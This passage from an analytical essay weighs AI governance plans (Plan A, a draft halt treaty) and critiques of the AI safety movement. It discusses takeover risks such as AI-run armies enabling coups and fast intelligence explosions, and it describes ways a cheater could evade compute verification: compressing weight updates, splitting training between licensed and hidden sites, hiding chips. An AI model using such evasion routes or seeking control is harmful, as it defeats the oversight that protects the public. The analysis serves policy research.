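A government that holds such powers is less dangerous if rules limit how it uses them. The lack of decision procedures that 1a3orn complains of therefore makes abuse more likely, as well as making agreement harder. In the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents settle a dispute over a new training method by bargaining, threatening and shouting at each other. More generally, the parties ban whatever most countries consider unsafe, with each country's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout". A small country, or a company whose research the United States and China disliked, would have nowhere to appeal.

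1a3orn doubts that the authors simply forgot to write the procedure, because any rule that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote. He also notes that the members make several wise decisions in the story, such as pausing at the right moment, though nothing in the arrangement makes such decisions likely. The authors want to escape the bad incentives of competing companies, but they have not examined the incentives of the body that would replace that competition.

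Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped critique the plan while the authors were writing it, has a broader complaint. According to Mowshowitz, Ngo calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and says that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. The authors have since pointed to a supplement that separates the two, and say they wish they had made the difference clearer. The difference matters here because a government using its powers well in the scenario is no evidence that a real one would.

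Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that instead of fixed procedures he has in mind something like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. The two governments distrusted and spied on each other, but hundreds of officials kept in constant touch and worked out each problem as it arose. The example shows that rivals can cooperate without detailed rules. But both could see that Germany was a threat, and the partnership broke down soon after Germany's defeat. Plan A would have to last through years in which the danger might seem remote.

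Friedman objects that Plan A treats the United States as a single machine under the president's command, when Congress controls the money, courts hear claims about property and constitutional rights, and the Senate must consent to treaties. He cites these checks as reasons the plan would be hard to carry out, but they would also protect Americans from its abuse. A president who could carry out the plan as quickly as the scenario describes would already have escaped many of the checks that critics want to keep.

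The lack of a procedure is most worrying where chips can be destroyed on command. 1a3orn compares this with nuclear deterrence, which relies on common knowledge. Each nuclear power knows that the other would see a launch, so the threat of retaliation stays tied to one event. No event that clear would mark the start of an intelligence explosion. 1a3orn concludes that a sensible government would expect a switch that destroys chips to be less reliable for its stated purpose and more likely to serve another purpose.

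Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees an advantage in the same design. A leader who used the switch would cause a worldwide shortage of computing power that hit his own country too, so he could not cut off people he disliked and exempt himself, as he could under many other schemes. That makes Plan A's switch a poor tool for routine repression, though it could still be a good one for blackmail, especially for a country that would lose less than its rival.

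The switch would be hard to drop from Plan A, because the plan lets the world's stock of chips grow. Tom Davidson calls the resulting danger "dry tinder", according to Mowshowitz. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster than without the deal if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. No court or legislature could respond in that time to a company or president who was about to gain control of a superintelligence.

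### Whether anyone would keep the safeguards

A commenter on 1a3orn's essay generalizes the fear of abuse. For any Plan X that makes AI safe and spreads power widely, he argues, there will be a nearly identical Plan X* that makes AI just as safe but leaves the power with whoever carries it out. The governments and companies able to carry out Plan X could also carry out Plan X*, and they would always choose Plan X* because they would do better under it. His example is Plan A with and without zero data retention. He asks why China, if it accepted the deal, would accept the version with privacy.

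He thinks involving several governments would not help, since they could negotiate with one another to shut everyone else out. He believes only a very alert public could prevent this, and he has little hope of that. He concludes that anything short of Plan S would concentrate power.

A Plan A author answered that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less bad than a single world dictator. 1a3orn questioned how much say the smaller democracies would get, since China would object to being outvoted. Alexander accepted part of the commenter's argument. He wrote that a less idealistic government could pass the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on open weights, and leave out the parts that spread it.

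If the argument held as a general rule, no government would ever give up power it could keep, yet some have accepted constitutions, independent courts and elections they might lose. They usually did so because other people had enough power to insist, or because each faction feared what its rivals would do with unlimited power.

That suggests Plan A's safeguards are more likely to last if they protect one government from another. The United States would defend inspections of Chinese data centres because they protect it from China, and China would defend inspections of American ones for the same reason. The privacy rules protect citizens from their own government, so neither government gains much by enforcing them on the other, and both might be glad to see them go. The openness of research falls in between, since rivals would want to see each other's methods but would not need to publish them.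 So 1a3orn is probably right that the privacy rules are the easiest part to detach, and right to ask for a mechanism that gives someone powerful a reason to keep them.

### Whether a race would concentrate power more

Advocates of a halt reply that it is naive to expect whoever wins a race to superintelligence to share it. Kokotajlo expects only one to three companies to be in the lead by then, probably all in the United States. He thinks these companies could destroy their competitors, and their country could overpower its rivals. Each would have reason to act quickly, before the others caught up.

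He expects a struggle between company heads and the president over who commands the AIs. Nuclear weapons are of little use to a president who wants to become a dictator, since he can hardly threaten to bomb his own cities, but a superintelligence would help him with propaganda, elections and internal intrigue. If AIs also ran a robot army, soldiers and police could no longer stop a coup by refusing to take part, which would remove one of the oldest limits on tyranny. That is a reason to fear a company with such an army as much as a state with one.

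Krier would be right to reply that this makes state power look worse too. A government that controlled such an army would be harder to resist than any government behind the horrors he has in mind. Kokotajlo agrees about the danger, but they disagree about whether a government is more likely to gain that control if governments are involved early, under rules that others can inspect, or if AI is left to companies that a government might later seize.

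Kokotajlo claims that Plan A would leave power less concentrated than the other plans his team considered would. He doesn't claim that power would be less concentrated than it is today. Whether that is a good enough case for the plan depends on what would happen without it. If AI would otherwise spread gradually through many firms, Plan A might give states new powers to solve a problem that would never have arisen. But today's balance of power will not last in any case if a few people are about to control systems that outthink everyone else.

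The writer Ramez Naam makes the first comparison. He says Plan A violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He considers China's oppression of its people a greater danger than runaway AI. He favours outside audits of AI companies, and says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff and a real risk of losing control.

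Mowshowitz replies that Naam is comparing Plan A with a world in which companies go at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. He asks how the plan's restrictions would compare with those governments would impose after an AI-assisted pandemic. In Kokotajlo's role-playing exercises, governments quite often agree to shut down AI, but usually after a superintelligence has already escaped control. Those exercises are weak evidence, but during Covid governments imposed sweeping restrictions that few people would have thought possible a few months earlier, so governments may still impose controls on AI later even if they reject them now.

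Mowshowitz also points out that American drug laws and pandemic rules intruded on people's lives more than Plan A would, without making the country a dictatorship. The comparison is evidence against the claim that any such control leads to tyranny, but a critic who also opposed those measures has no reason to be persuaded.

Krier has suggested that people's reactions depend on whether they most fear AIs taking over, companies taking over, or governments abusing their power. Mowshowitz thinks their reactions should depend mainly on whether they expect superintelligence. A Plan A author likewise called this the central disagreement and said almost everything else follows from it. But a reader answered that he firmly believed in superintelligence and was sceptical of the plan partly for that reason. If AI is going to be that powerful, it matters even more who controls the inspectors, so expecting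 superintelligence strengthens the fear of government abuse as well as the fear of AI takeover.

Buterin is unsure how AI will develop. If he were confident that it would remain an ordinary technology, he would join the critics. If he expected superintelligence by 2030, he would be closer to Plan A, which he calls naive, but less so than the alternatives, which are "naive squared". He suggests that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. Governments would then hold the new powers only if events had borne out the fears behind them. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the bargain, since people have crossed earlier red lines with almost no hesitation. Governments would also take up their new powers during a crisis, when people are least inclined to argue about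 safeguards, which is a problem Krier sees in emergency measures generally.

Alexander says that anyone who rejects Plan A should explain how else to stop a few companies from gaining so much power. In *Introducing Plan A* he reports that Kokotajlo meant the plan as a minimum against which to judge other visions of the future. It is fair to ask critics who expect superintelligence what they would do about it, but they don't need a complete plan of their own to point out that Plan A lacks a way to enforce its privacy rules.

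### The same objections to the draft treaty

The draft treaty's numerical limits on training partly answer 1a3orn's complaint about procedure, because an official who applies a number has less room to favour friends than one who judges each new method. But exceptions would still be discretionary, and the council's consensus rule would give most of the final say to two governments, one of which is not a democracy.

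It also restricts speech more than Plan A does. Its monitoring of researchers would mostly affect a few thousand people at the leading companies, far fewer than the billions who might use AI under Plan A, but its ban on teaching prohibited methods applies to anyone who might teach them. A government could use the ban against an academic who knew those methods and had criticised its AI policy.

The draft's safeguards against abuse mostly protect countries from one another. Its whistleblower rules help individuals who report a secret project, but it offers much less help to people whose own government misuses the monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept this kind of risk because they consider it smaller than the risk of a handful of people controlling a superintelligence.

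That judgment is easier to defend for a halt than for Plan A. If AI stopped near its present level, governments would gain new powers of inspection, but the systems they inspected would not go on to run the economy and the army. The commenter who devised Plan X* and one of Plan A's authors thought Plan S might concentrate power less. People who expect superintelligence and fear government power above all therefore have some reason to prefer the stricter policy.

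But a halt could have its own version of Plan X*, in which governments stop everyone else and carry on in secret. In the AI Futures Project discussion, a commenter proposed limiting advanced AI knowledge to vetted researchers, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant objected that if somebody discovered a method that needed few chips, both governments would know it and the public would not, and each government could use it without telling the other. The commenter replied that keeping the method secret would still be better than publishing it, because secrecy would delay superintelligence, though he expected extinction to follow within three years anyway.

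A halt meant to protect against concentrated power must therefore cover governments and militaries too, as the one Yudkowsky called for in *TIME* would. Exempting the state would give it the monopoly that both Krier and Kokotajlo fear.

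## The objection that the campaign has sped up AI and sought power for itself

Other critics focus more on the record of the people asking for a halt. Landau-Taylor makes the harshest version of this argument in the essay cited earlier for his doubts about declining institutions. He writes that for two decades a coalition has spread the belief that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful. Its core comes from the rationalists, an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays, and from effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to decide how to do the most good. In his account, their warnings inspired software entrepreneurs to start the leading AI companies. The coalition is now telling governments the same thing, and he expects governments to respond by developing AI for their armies.

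He says that anyone could have foreseen this. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them then the head of MIRI, why they thought raising awareness would help when it might inspire people to build the AI they feared. He recalls that both knew the argument and found it plausible, but neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would outweigh that risk. He had imagined a race against foreign governments, but the race that followed was between American companies competing for profit.

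### What the movement contributed to the companies

Yudkowsky's link with DeepMind is well documented. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and two colleagues wanted money to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine that could do anything the brain can do. Few investors were interested. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 80 interviews. Thiel and his firm put in £1.4 million and became DeepMind's first major investors. A review of Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* adds that Yudkowsky met Hassabis through Shane Legg, another founder, at a conference for people who believed that such machines were coming.

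Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding, but Hassabis already had the ambition and had come to America to raise money for it. Hassabis says he had prepared for the meeting with Thiel for a year, so he might well have found another way to reach Thiel. Landau-Taylor also calls Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the movement, a critical early investor, but Tallinn says his fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

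Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind is a clearer case of a warning that attracted money. Musk told Hassabis he planned to colonise Mars so people could escape disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed them there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested to be closer to the technology. But the warning came from a founder who was looking for rich backers, and no campaigner had to be involved.

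The movement influenced OpenAI more through its ideas than through its introductions. In 2015 Musk quarrelled with Larry Page, then the head of Google, over whether machines would destroy humanity. Musk had also lost his influence over DeepMind when Google bought it. According to Metz and colleagues, he started OpenAI as a rival laboratory because he was angry about the loss and thought Page dangerously optimistic. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Altman, his partner in the venture, credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start it. Altman was in a position to know, but he may also benefit from sharing the responsibility with one of his best-known critics.

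Some of Landau-Taylor's other evidence is weaker. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, signed a letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference in January 2015, about eleven months before the company began. Their signatures show that they had met the same ideas, but not that the conference led to the company. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruist groups, directed $30 million to OpenAI. The grant helped a little, but the company was already more than a year old, and the sum was 3 per cent of the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019. In return Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's giving, got a seat on the board, but this influence did not restrain the company. Helen Toner, an effective altruist who had worked for him, later took over the seat and joined the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023.

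Anthropic owes the most to the movement. Dario Amodei, who had ties to effective altruism, led OpenAI's work on GPT-3 and disliked the company's commercial turn. He and some colleagues tried to persuade the board to push Altman out. When that failed they left, and in 2021 about 15 of them founded Anthropic to build AI the way effective altruists thought it should be built, under very tight controls. Landau-Taylor also emphasizes that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the founders. The marriage explains why Karnofsky had to leave OpenAI's board, but Anthropic was founded because of the movement's beliefs.

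The movement may have sped up AI more through research than through money. *What just happened?* (2026), a post by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how people who meant to work on alignment helped to produce ChatGPT. They developed a method of training language models on human judgements of their answers, which they hoped would make the models do what people wanted. It also made the models much more pleasant to use. Other researchers built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. One member of that team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". Amodei justified building larger models partly by arguing that alignment researchers needed a model capable of discussing human values with them.

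Paul Christiano, who worked on the training method, believes that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had just trained it on examples of good conversations. The post's author doubts this. In OpenAI's own tests, people preferred a model trained on human judgements to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The tests show that the method was powerful, but not how well a simpler one would have worked.

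Oliver Habryka, a movement insider who runs the discussion site LessWrong, said in 2023 that the movement had played a "pretty substantial role" in founding all three companies and seemed to have made AI arrive considerably sooner. He said he would feel better about a world without any of the companies, though he was quite uncertain. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted him in *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) but congratulated the movement on its influence.

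### Whether AI would have come anyway

The usual reply is that other people would have built the same systems. Large companies such as Google, Baidu and Facebook had their own reasons to invest and did not need Yudkowsky to tell them that neural networks were valuable. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. Baidu, a Chinese company, offered them $12 million to join it. They held an auction instead and stopped it at $44 million, while Baidu and Google were still bidding, because they wanted to work for Google. Google later paid $650 million for DeepMind, which Facebook had also tried to buy.

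But not everyone working on AI was trying to build a general intelligence. Altman recalls in Fortune (2025) that AGI was so far from the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him about it. Bill Gates still doubted in 2022 that large language models could work, until OpenAI showed him GPT-4 answering 59 of 60 advanced biology questions correctly. Google had its own language models but had not made them central to its strategy, and it rushed out a chatbot only after ChatGPT succeeded. The people who took AGI seriously early on seem to have built this kind of AI sooner than others would have. It would probably have come without them, but perhaps some years later, and nobody has a good way to estimate how many.

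Tallinn, who also invested in Anthropic, argues more narrowly that venture capitalists would have funded it if he had refused, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. That may be true, but capable researchers were scarcer than money. From 2015, effective altruist leaders invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences, and Landau-Taylor thinks the movement supplied a substantial share of the companies' best researchers.

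*What just happened?* also questions the excuse that somebody else would have done it. In the years before ChatGPT, that somebody would most likely have been another group of researchers who worried about alignment and gave the same excuse. If all of them had refused, the delay could have been much longer than any one of them could have caused alone. The post is also sceptical of researchers who said they were using up an overhang so that later progress would be slower. They used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that some other shortage would hold AI back. The post does not claim to be sure that faster progress has been bad for the world, but it confidently argues that people who keep bringing about the opposite of what they intend should not have great power.

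Yudkowsky and MIRI can answer that they oppose the companies that others in the movement joined. This is a good answer for Anthropic and ChatGPT, but a weaker one for DeepMind, because Yudkowsky made the introduction himself, and *What just happened?* says that MIRI once tried to build an AGI of its own because it doubted that anyone could align the ordinary kind. Their past mistakes are also a weak argument against a treaty, because if a halt would prevent extinction, it would do so whoever proposed it.

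### Whether governments will build what they are warned about

Landau-Taylor's prediction about governments matters more to the case for a halt, because it concerns what the campaign will do next. He argues that for a hundred years the United States has responded to every powerful new technology by organising research for military use. He expects the researchers now at AI companies to move to military laboratories and keep talking about safety there.

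"Every" is too strong, since the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, though only after spending a quarter of a century developing them. But much of what has happened since Landau-Taylor wrote in January 2025 fits his prediction. That July the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In November Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. DeepMind's founders had sold their company on condition that Google would not use its technology for military purposes, but Mallaby's reviewer notes that Google now sells military technology to the government.

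Private companies still do the frontier research, however, and armies are among their customers. That falls short of the state takeover he predicted. The warnings also probably did not cause the military's interest. The Trump administration mostly talks about beating China, and Trump rejected regulation within hours of the company heads' call for a slower pace. Because his administration dismisses the danger, its actions do not show how a government that believed in the danger would act.

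The US government has also regulated AI a little. It temporarily banned Claude Fable, and Trump signed an order calling on companies to give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before they release them to other partners. These steps do not refute Landau-Taylor, since a government can restrict a technology for everyone else while developing it for war. Governments strictly regulated nuclear power in the same decades that they built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

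The most dangerous case is a government that believes superintelligence would be powerful but doubts that it would turn on its owner, and officials might readily think this way. Grace's game gives a rough idea of the effect. When extinction was ten times as bad as defeat and the winner gained ten units, mutual restraint became stable once the chance of disaster, *p*, reached about 8 per cent. If a campaign convinced both governments that the winner would gain twenty units, racing alone would be worth 19 − 120*p*, and they would need to put the danger at about 16 per cent before restraint was stable. A campaign that doubles the apparent prize therefore has to roughly double the apparent danger to keep the temptation to race from growing.

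Yudkowsky's message is better suited to this than most, because he says nobody can use the prize. His proposed halt also covers militaries. Landau-Taylor calls the plan a bad one, with absurd premises and a terrible loss of liberty. But he concedes that it would help with the problem if all its premises were true, which he says of no other political proposal. His complaint that regulation would merely move the same research from companies to the army applies mainly to campaigners who want to slow private firms.

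Advocates can also say that people have a right to hear about a danger to their lives, even if some react badly. For years much of the movement kept quiet. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) explains that many researchers avoided public attention for fear of starting a race, and that Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* partly motivated OpenAI's founding. So the fear was reasonable. But the warnings probably did most to spread the ambition to build superintelligence when hardly anyone shared it, and silence would achieve much less now that companies advertise their plans and the president says that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

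### The charge that the movement seeks power

Richard Ngo, a critic of Plan A, worked at OpenAI when he published *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He describes the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems, recruits students, gives jobs and grants preferentially to people who share its worries, and tries to keep research and model weights from being released. He does not accuse its members of selfishness, and he accepts that nobody can get anything done without acquiring some power. But an outsider cannot easily tell people who want power to prevent a disaster from people who simply want power, since both do much the same things.

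Ngo thinks the community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do because it judges actions by their results, feels a strong sense of urgency and concentrates on elites. He says society defends itself against people who seem to be gathering power, whatever they say about their motives, through such things as hostile journalism, criticism of billionaire philanthropy and a movement in favour of open-source AI. He also says that people who are much better at winning power struggles will join in as control over AI becomes more valuable.

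He suggests that the community put more effort into legitimacy by informing the public and designing ways to prevent any group from gaining too much power. He would also care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, because capable people will take the risks seriously as the evidence grows. Most of all, he wants people to stop thinking that their job is to ensure a good outcome. People who think that way will try to control everyone who might spoil the plan. This will provoke resistance, which will make them more worried and lead them to seek more control.

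A reader who later returned to the essay found it of little practical use. The reader thought American politics would polarise any sufficiently prominent issue, however modestly its advocates behaved. That may be right about American elections, but it does not address Ngo's point about trust.

Landau-Taylor gives examples of the conduct Ngo describes. Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, an influential research institute, $10.5 million in 2023 for work on AI governance. RAND's president, a longtime effective altruist, could spend the money at his discretion. Landau-Taylor remarks that delay makes sense for someone who plans to take power personally and needs more time.

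The draft treaty gives the final say to the United States and China and gives MIRI no formal role, which partly counts against the suspicion that the campaign seeks power for itself. But the body that ran the system would need experts on dangerous AI, and many of them would probably come from the movement. Ngo would advise choosing them for competence and letting people outside the movement check their work.

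The campaign's opponents seek power too, and often have more money. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a group of pro-AI political committees backed by investors and AI executives, has raised more than $75 million and claims $140 million. Landau-Taylor puts Open Philanthropy's grants to small AI policy organisations at about $15 million in 2024. These figures cover different periods and kinds of spending, but they suggest that the movement is not the only organised interest in the dispute. They don't show that either side's arguments are wrong.

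### Suspicion of the companies that ask for a slowdown

Some critics are concerned first with the power of companies. The 2023 pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on large language models. Within days, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and the paper's other listed authors published a statement against the letter. They objected that it focused on imagined future minds and ignored harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted regulation that would force companies to be open about their systems and answer for them. Musk gave such critics further reason for distrust by signing the pause letter and then announcing his own AI company that July.

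The suspicion returned in September 2026, when the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, wrote in The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* that the proposal might be a way to head off government regulation as pressure for it grew in Congress and among voters. She asked who would choose the evaluators, and whether companies that profit from AI should decide how much risk everyone else must accept. She also said American antitrust law might treat an agreement between the leading companies as a cartel.

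Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that the companies will slow down. It argues that scientific rivals may be able to hold back but commercial rivals rarely do, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both want to dominate the market before they sell shares to the public. It cites the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died as a result.

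A cartel would help the companies with the problem that Homeland Security Newswire describes. A company loses customers to its rivals if it slows down alone. By agreeing to slow down together, the companies would keep their positions and could spend less on the race. Such an agreement might both make AI safer and protect the leading firms. Outsiders can't easily establish the companies' motives, but they can examine the terms. An agreement that public inspectors enforce and that lets newcomers compete up to the same safety limit protects the incumbents less than one they run themselves.

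Ramos welcomes the slowdown. She wants governments to call for it themselves, which would remove much of the mistrust, and to use the time to build an independent regulator with enough experts. Her objection to Amodei's plan is therefore close to an argument for enforcing limits by law. Yudkowsky and Soares also want this, and they do not own an AI company that a freeze would protect.

### The missing public

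Organisers on the left think the movement is naive in a different way, because it has tried to persuade powerful people in private and neglected the voters who could put pressure on them. In March 2026 a protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. Meanwhile, an NBC News poll found that, on balance, American voters viewed AI more negatively than they viewed ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that campaigners worried about extinction would never match the industry's money unless they allied themselves with people angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres.

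Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement that campaigns on everything would drop the concern that matters most. He thinks that popular demands do not always make good policy, and that a badly run campaign could squander the movement's reputation for expertise. A 2025 survey supports part of his worry, since extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group it covered. McCoy's side draws the opposite conclusion from the same result, arguing that a cause almost nobody puts first will not become law on its own.

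A broader movement would also attract angrier people. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online chat, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organised politics gives frightened people an alternative to violence, and points out that decades of climate activism did not bring a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

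Yudkowsky and Soares have begun to look for allies. In February 2026 they met Senator Sanders at MIRI's offices. The bill Sanders later proposed with Ocasio-Cortez gives Leicht's worry some support, because it targets new data centres, which many voters dislike, rather than the training of more dangerous models. An alliance with one wing of one party could also lose the movement support in the other party, and a treaty with China would need two thirds of the Senate.

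## Whether an agreement could be verified, and for how long

Each government in Grace's race game needed some assurance that its rival would hold back too. Whether inspection could provide that assurance depends on what inspectors could see and how quickly a cheater could succeed.

### What inspectors would look for

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey methods of verification. They assume that the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors, and they want inspection to make a forbidden training run take at least 100 times as long. Scher also helped draft the treaty, so he has a stake in whether an agreement could be verified, but he and Thiergart openly acknowledge that much of the equipment does not yet exist.

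Verification would rely on tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and probably only a small fraction hold AI chips. Satellites can photograph a large one under construction but are unlikely to show which kind it is. Scher and Thiergart think a search for hidden sites might work if each held more than 50,000 AI chips. But the draft treaty would regulate clusters of more than 16 chips, so a search would have to find sites about 3,000 times smaller. Public monitoring of China is thin even for large sites, though intelligence agencies presumably know more. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which draws on data from the research group Epoch AI, notes that only three of 86 verified sites are Chinese, because outsiders can confirm little there from open sources.

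Chips are easier to track if inspectors start at the factory. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could watch each factory and trace its output to declared data centres. There they would check the serial numbers of a random sample, install cameras and monitor the exits, much as American and Soviet inspectors once watched each other's missile factories. This needs no new technology, and nobody has to show an inspector any code. The millions of chips already in use are harder to track because no central register of them exists. Rodriguez and Cox report Plan A's estimate that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. A cheater would look for chips in the other 1 per cent, or hide some before the agreement began.

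People can also reveal a secret project. Inspectors could track the experts who design and make advanced chips, as well as the AI researchers whom the draft treaty would monitor. Whistleblowers could expose almost any kind of false declaration, including some that no instrument would detect.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Counting chips does not show how they are being used. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists the division of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors could check now or soon. Scher and Thiergart are less confident about this when the operator is trying to deceive inspectors. Chips may draw power differently in training and in inference, for instance, but a cheater could imitate the permitted pattern by letting training run 20 per cent slower.

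The table gives the main methods. Where it states a number of years, the figure is Scher and Thiergart's estimate.

| Method | What it can show or prevent | Access required | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register, chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they should | Entry to data centres, but no code | Mostly within a year |
| Factory monitoring | Chips diverted before sale | Entry to factories | Existing technology |
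| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Chips connected to the internet | 2 to 4 years |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Stops the groups from training one large model efficiently | Entry and control of network equipment, but no code | Small changes to existing equipment |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | Whether the chips did the work their owner declared | Code, data and often weights | Needs computers that both sides trust |
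| Secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is computing | Temporary access to every chip | 1 to 2 years, then about a year to produce and fit |

These lead times run from the start of a serious programme, not from the survey's publication.

Slow links between racks of chips would hinder training but still let a chatbot answer users, because chips in training must keep exchanging large updates to the model's weights, while a chatbot's answers are only small amounts of text. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, an update takes one byte per weight, and inspectors limit each rack to 10 megabytes a second. Sending a single update would then take about 28 hours.

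A cheater could compress the updates and send them less often. The developers of Covenant-72B, a much smaller model, compressed theirs 146-fold and sent them once every 30 training steps. If this worked for a trillion-weight model whose steps took ten seconds each, every five minutes of computing would require about 46 minutes of sending. Training would be about ten times slower, well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want. But Covenant's developers linked only about 20 groups of chips, and nobody knows whether the method works with thousands. The limit would also hamper lawful services that handle video.

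Re-running jobs gives stronger evidence. The owner keeps an unalterable record of every job, and inspectors repeat a few at random to see whether the results match. If they repeated one job in a thousand and a cheater had hidden 3,000 forbidden jobs among the rest, the chance of missing all of them would be about 5 per cent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines this sampling with physical isolation and regular wiping of the chips' memory, using equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres. It is a working draft, published partly so that engineers could find its mistakes. Some parts need work, including the memory wiping. In an early test by the company Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of memory untouched, though storing data outside the rack might reduce the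 time to less than an hour.

Governments would worry about what the inspectors' computer might leak. If isolating it limited leaks to a thousand bits a second, stealing a trillion-weight model would take about 250 years, but a one-page description of a new algorithm could get out in half a minute. This is a smaller problem for Plan A, which would publish most algorithms anyway, than for a treaty that tried to keep them secret.

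These checks on declared chips could miss training that is split between a licensed data centre and a hidden site. Much of today's training consists of having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. A cheater could generate the attempts in licensed data centres, where the work would look like ordinary use, and send them to a small secret site that updated the weights. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the data entering and leaving licensed data centres as well as the computation inside them.

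Scher and Thiergart still conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, because physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Where it cannot, governments could use Kokotajlo's stopgap of checking that the machines are switched off.

### How AI compares with nuclear material

Scher and Thiergart think governments would have to take AI chips about as seriously as they take nuclear material. The production of chips is in some ways easier to control, because advanced chips come from a few factories that depend on extremely specialised machines, while many countries have uranium deposits. Scher and Thiergart think controls on those machines could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

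Once AI chips leave the factory, they are harder to inspect than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so instruments can identify them, but a stolen AI chip looks from a distance like any other computer part. Nuclear inspectors can also measure how close a material is to military use. The uranium in fuel for most nuclear power stations is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a uranium bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. An AI chip can switch from running a model that answers customers' questions to training a forbidden one without any physical change.

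Nobody can confiscate the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons or AI. But a bomb requires a minimum amount of nuclear material, however clever its designers are, and nobody knows of a similar minimum amount of computing power for dangerous AI. If algorithms kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that the treaty's drafters cite, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. The weights of a finished model are even harder to control, because a thief can copy them without removing the original, so nothing would be missing from an inventory as it would be if plutonium were stolen.

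### Why the time to respond shrinks

Finding a violation helps only if governments still have time to act. Suppose a covert site needs 12 months to reach the level at which everyone else has stopped. With twice as many chips, and the work divided perfectly among them, it would need six. If better algorithms then halved the computation required, it would need three. If inspectors take four months to find the site and governments take two more to respond, the response would come with six months to spare in the first case, with none in the second, and three months too late in the third.

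Doubling the chips would probably not halve the time, because researchers also need ideas and some experiments must wait for others. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research. Under that assumption, twice as many chips would cut the 12 months to about 8.5.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both pause when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems, but their stock of compute keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. That is twice its original lag, because at first about four fifths of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. If it resumed after a year in which both countries complied, it would need 8.61 months,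 and after two years, 5.74. The time falls because the follower's computing power grows during the pause while neither country's AI improves.

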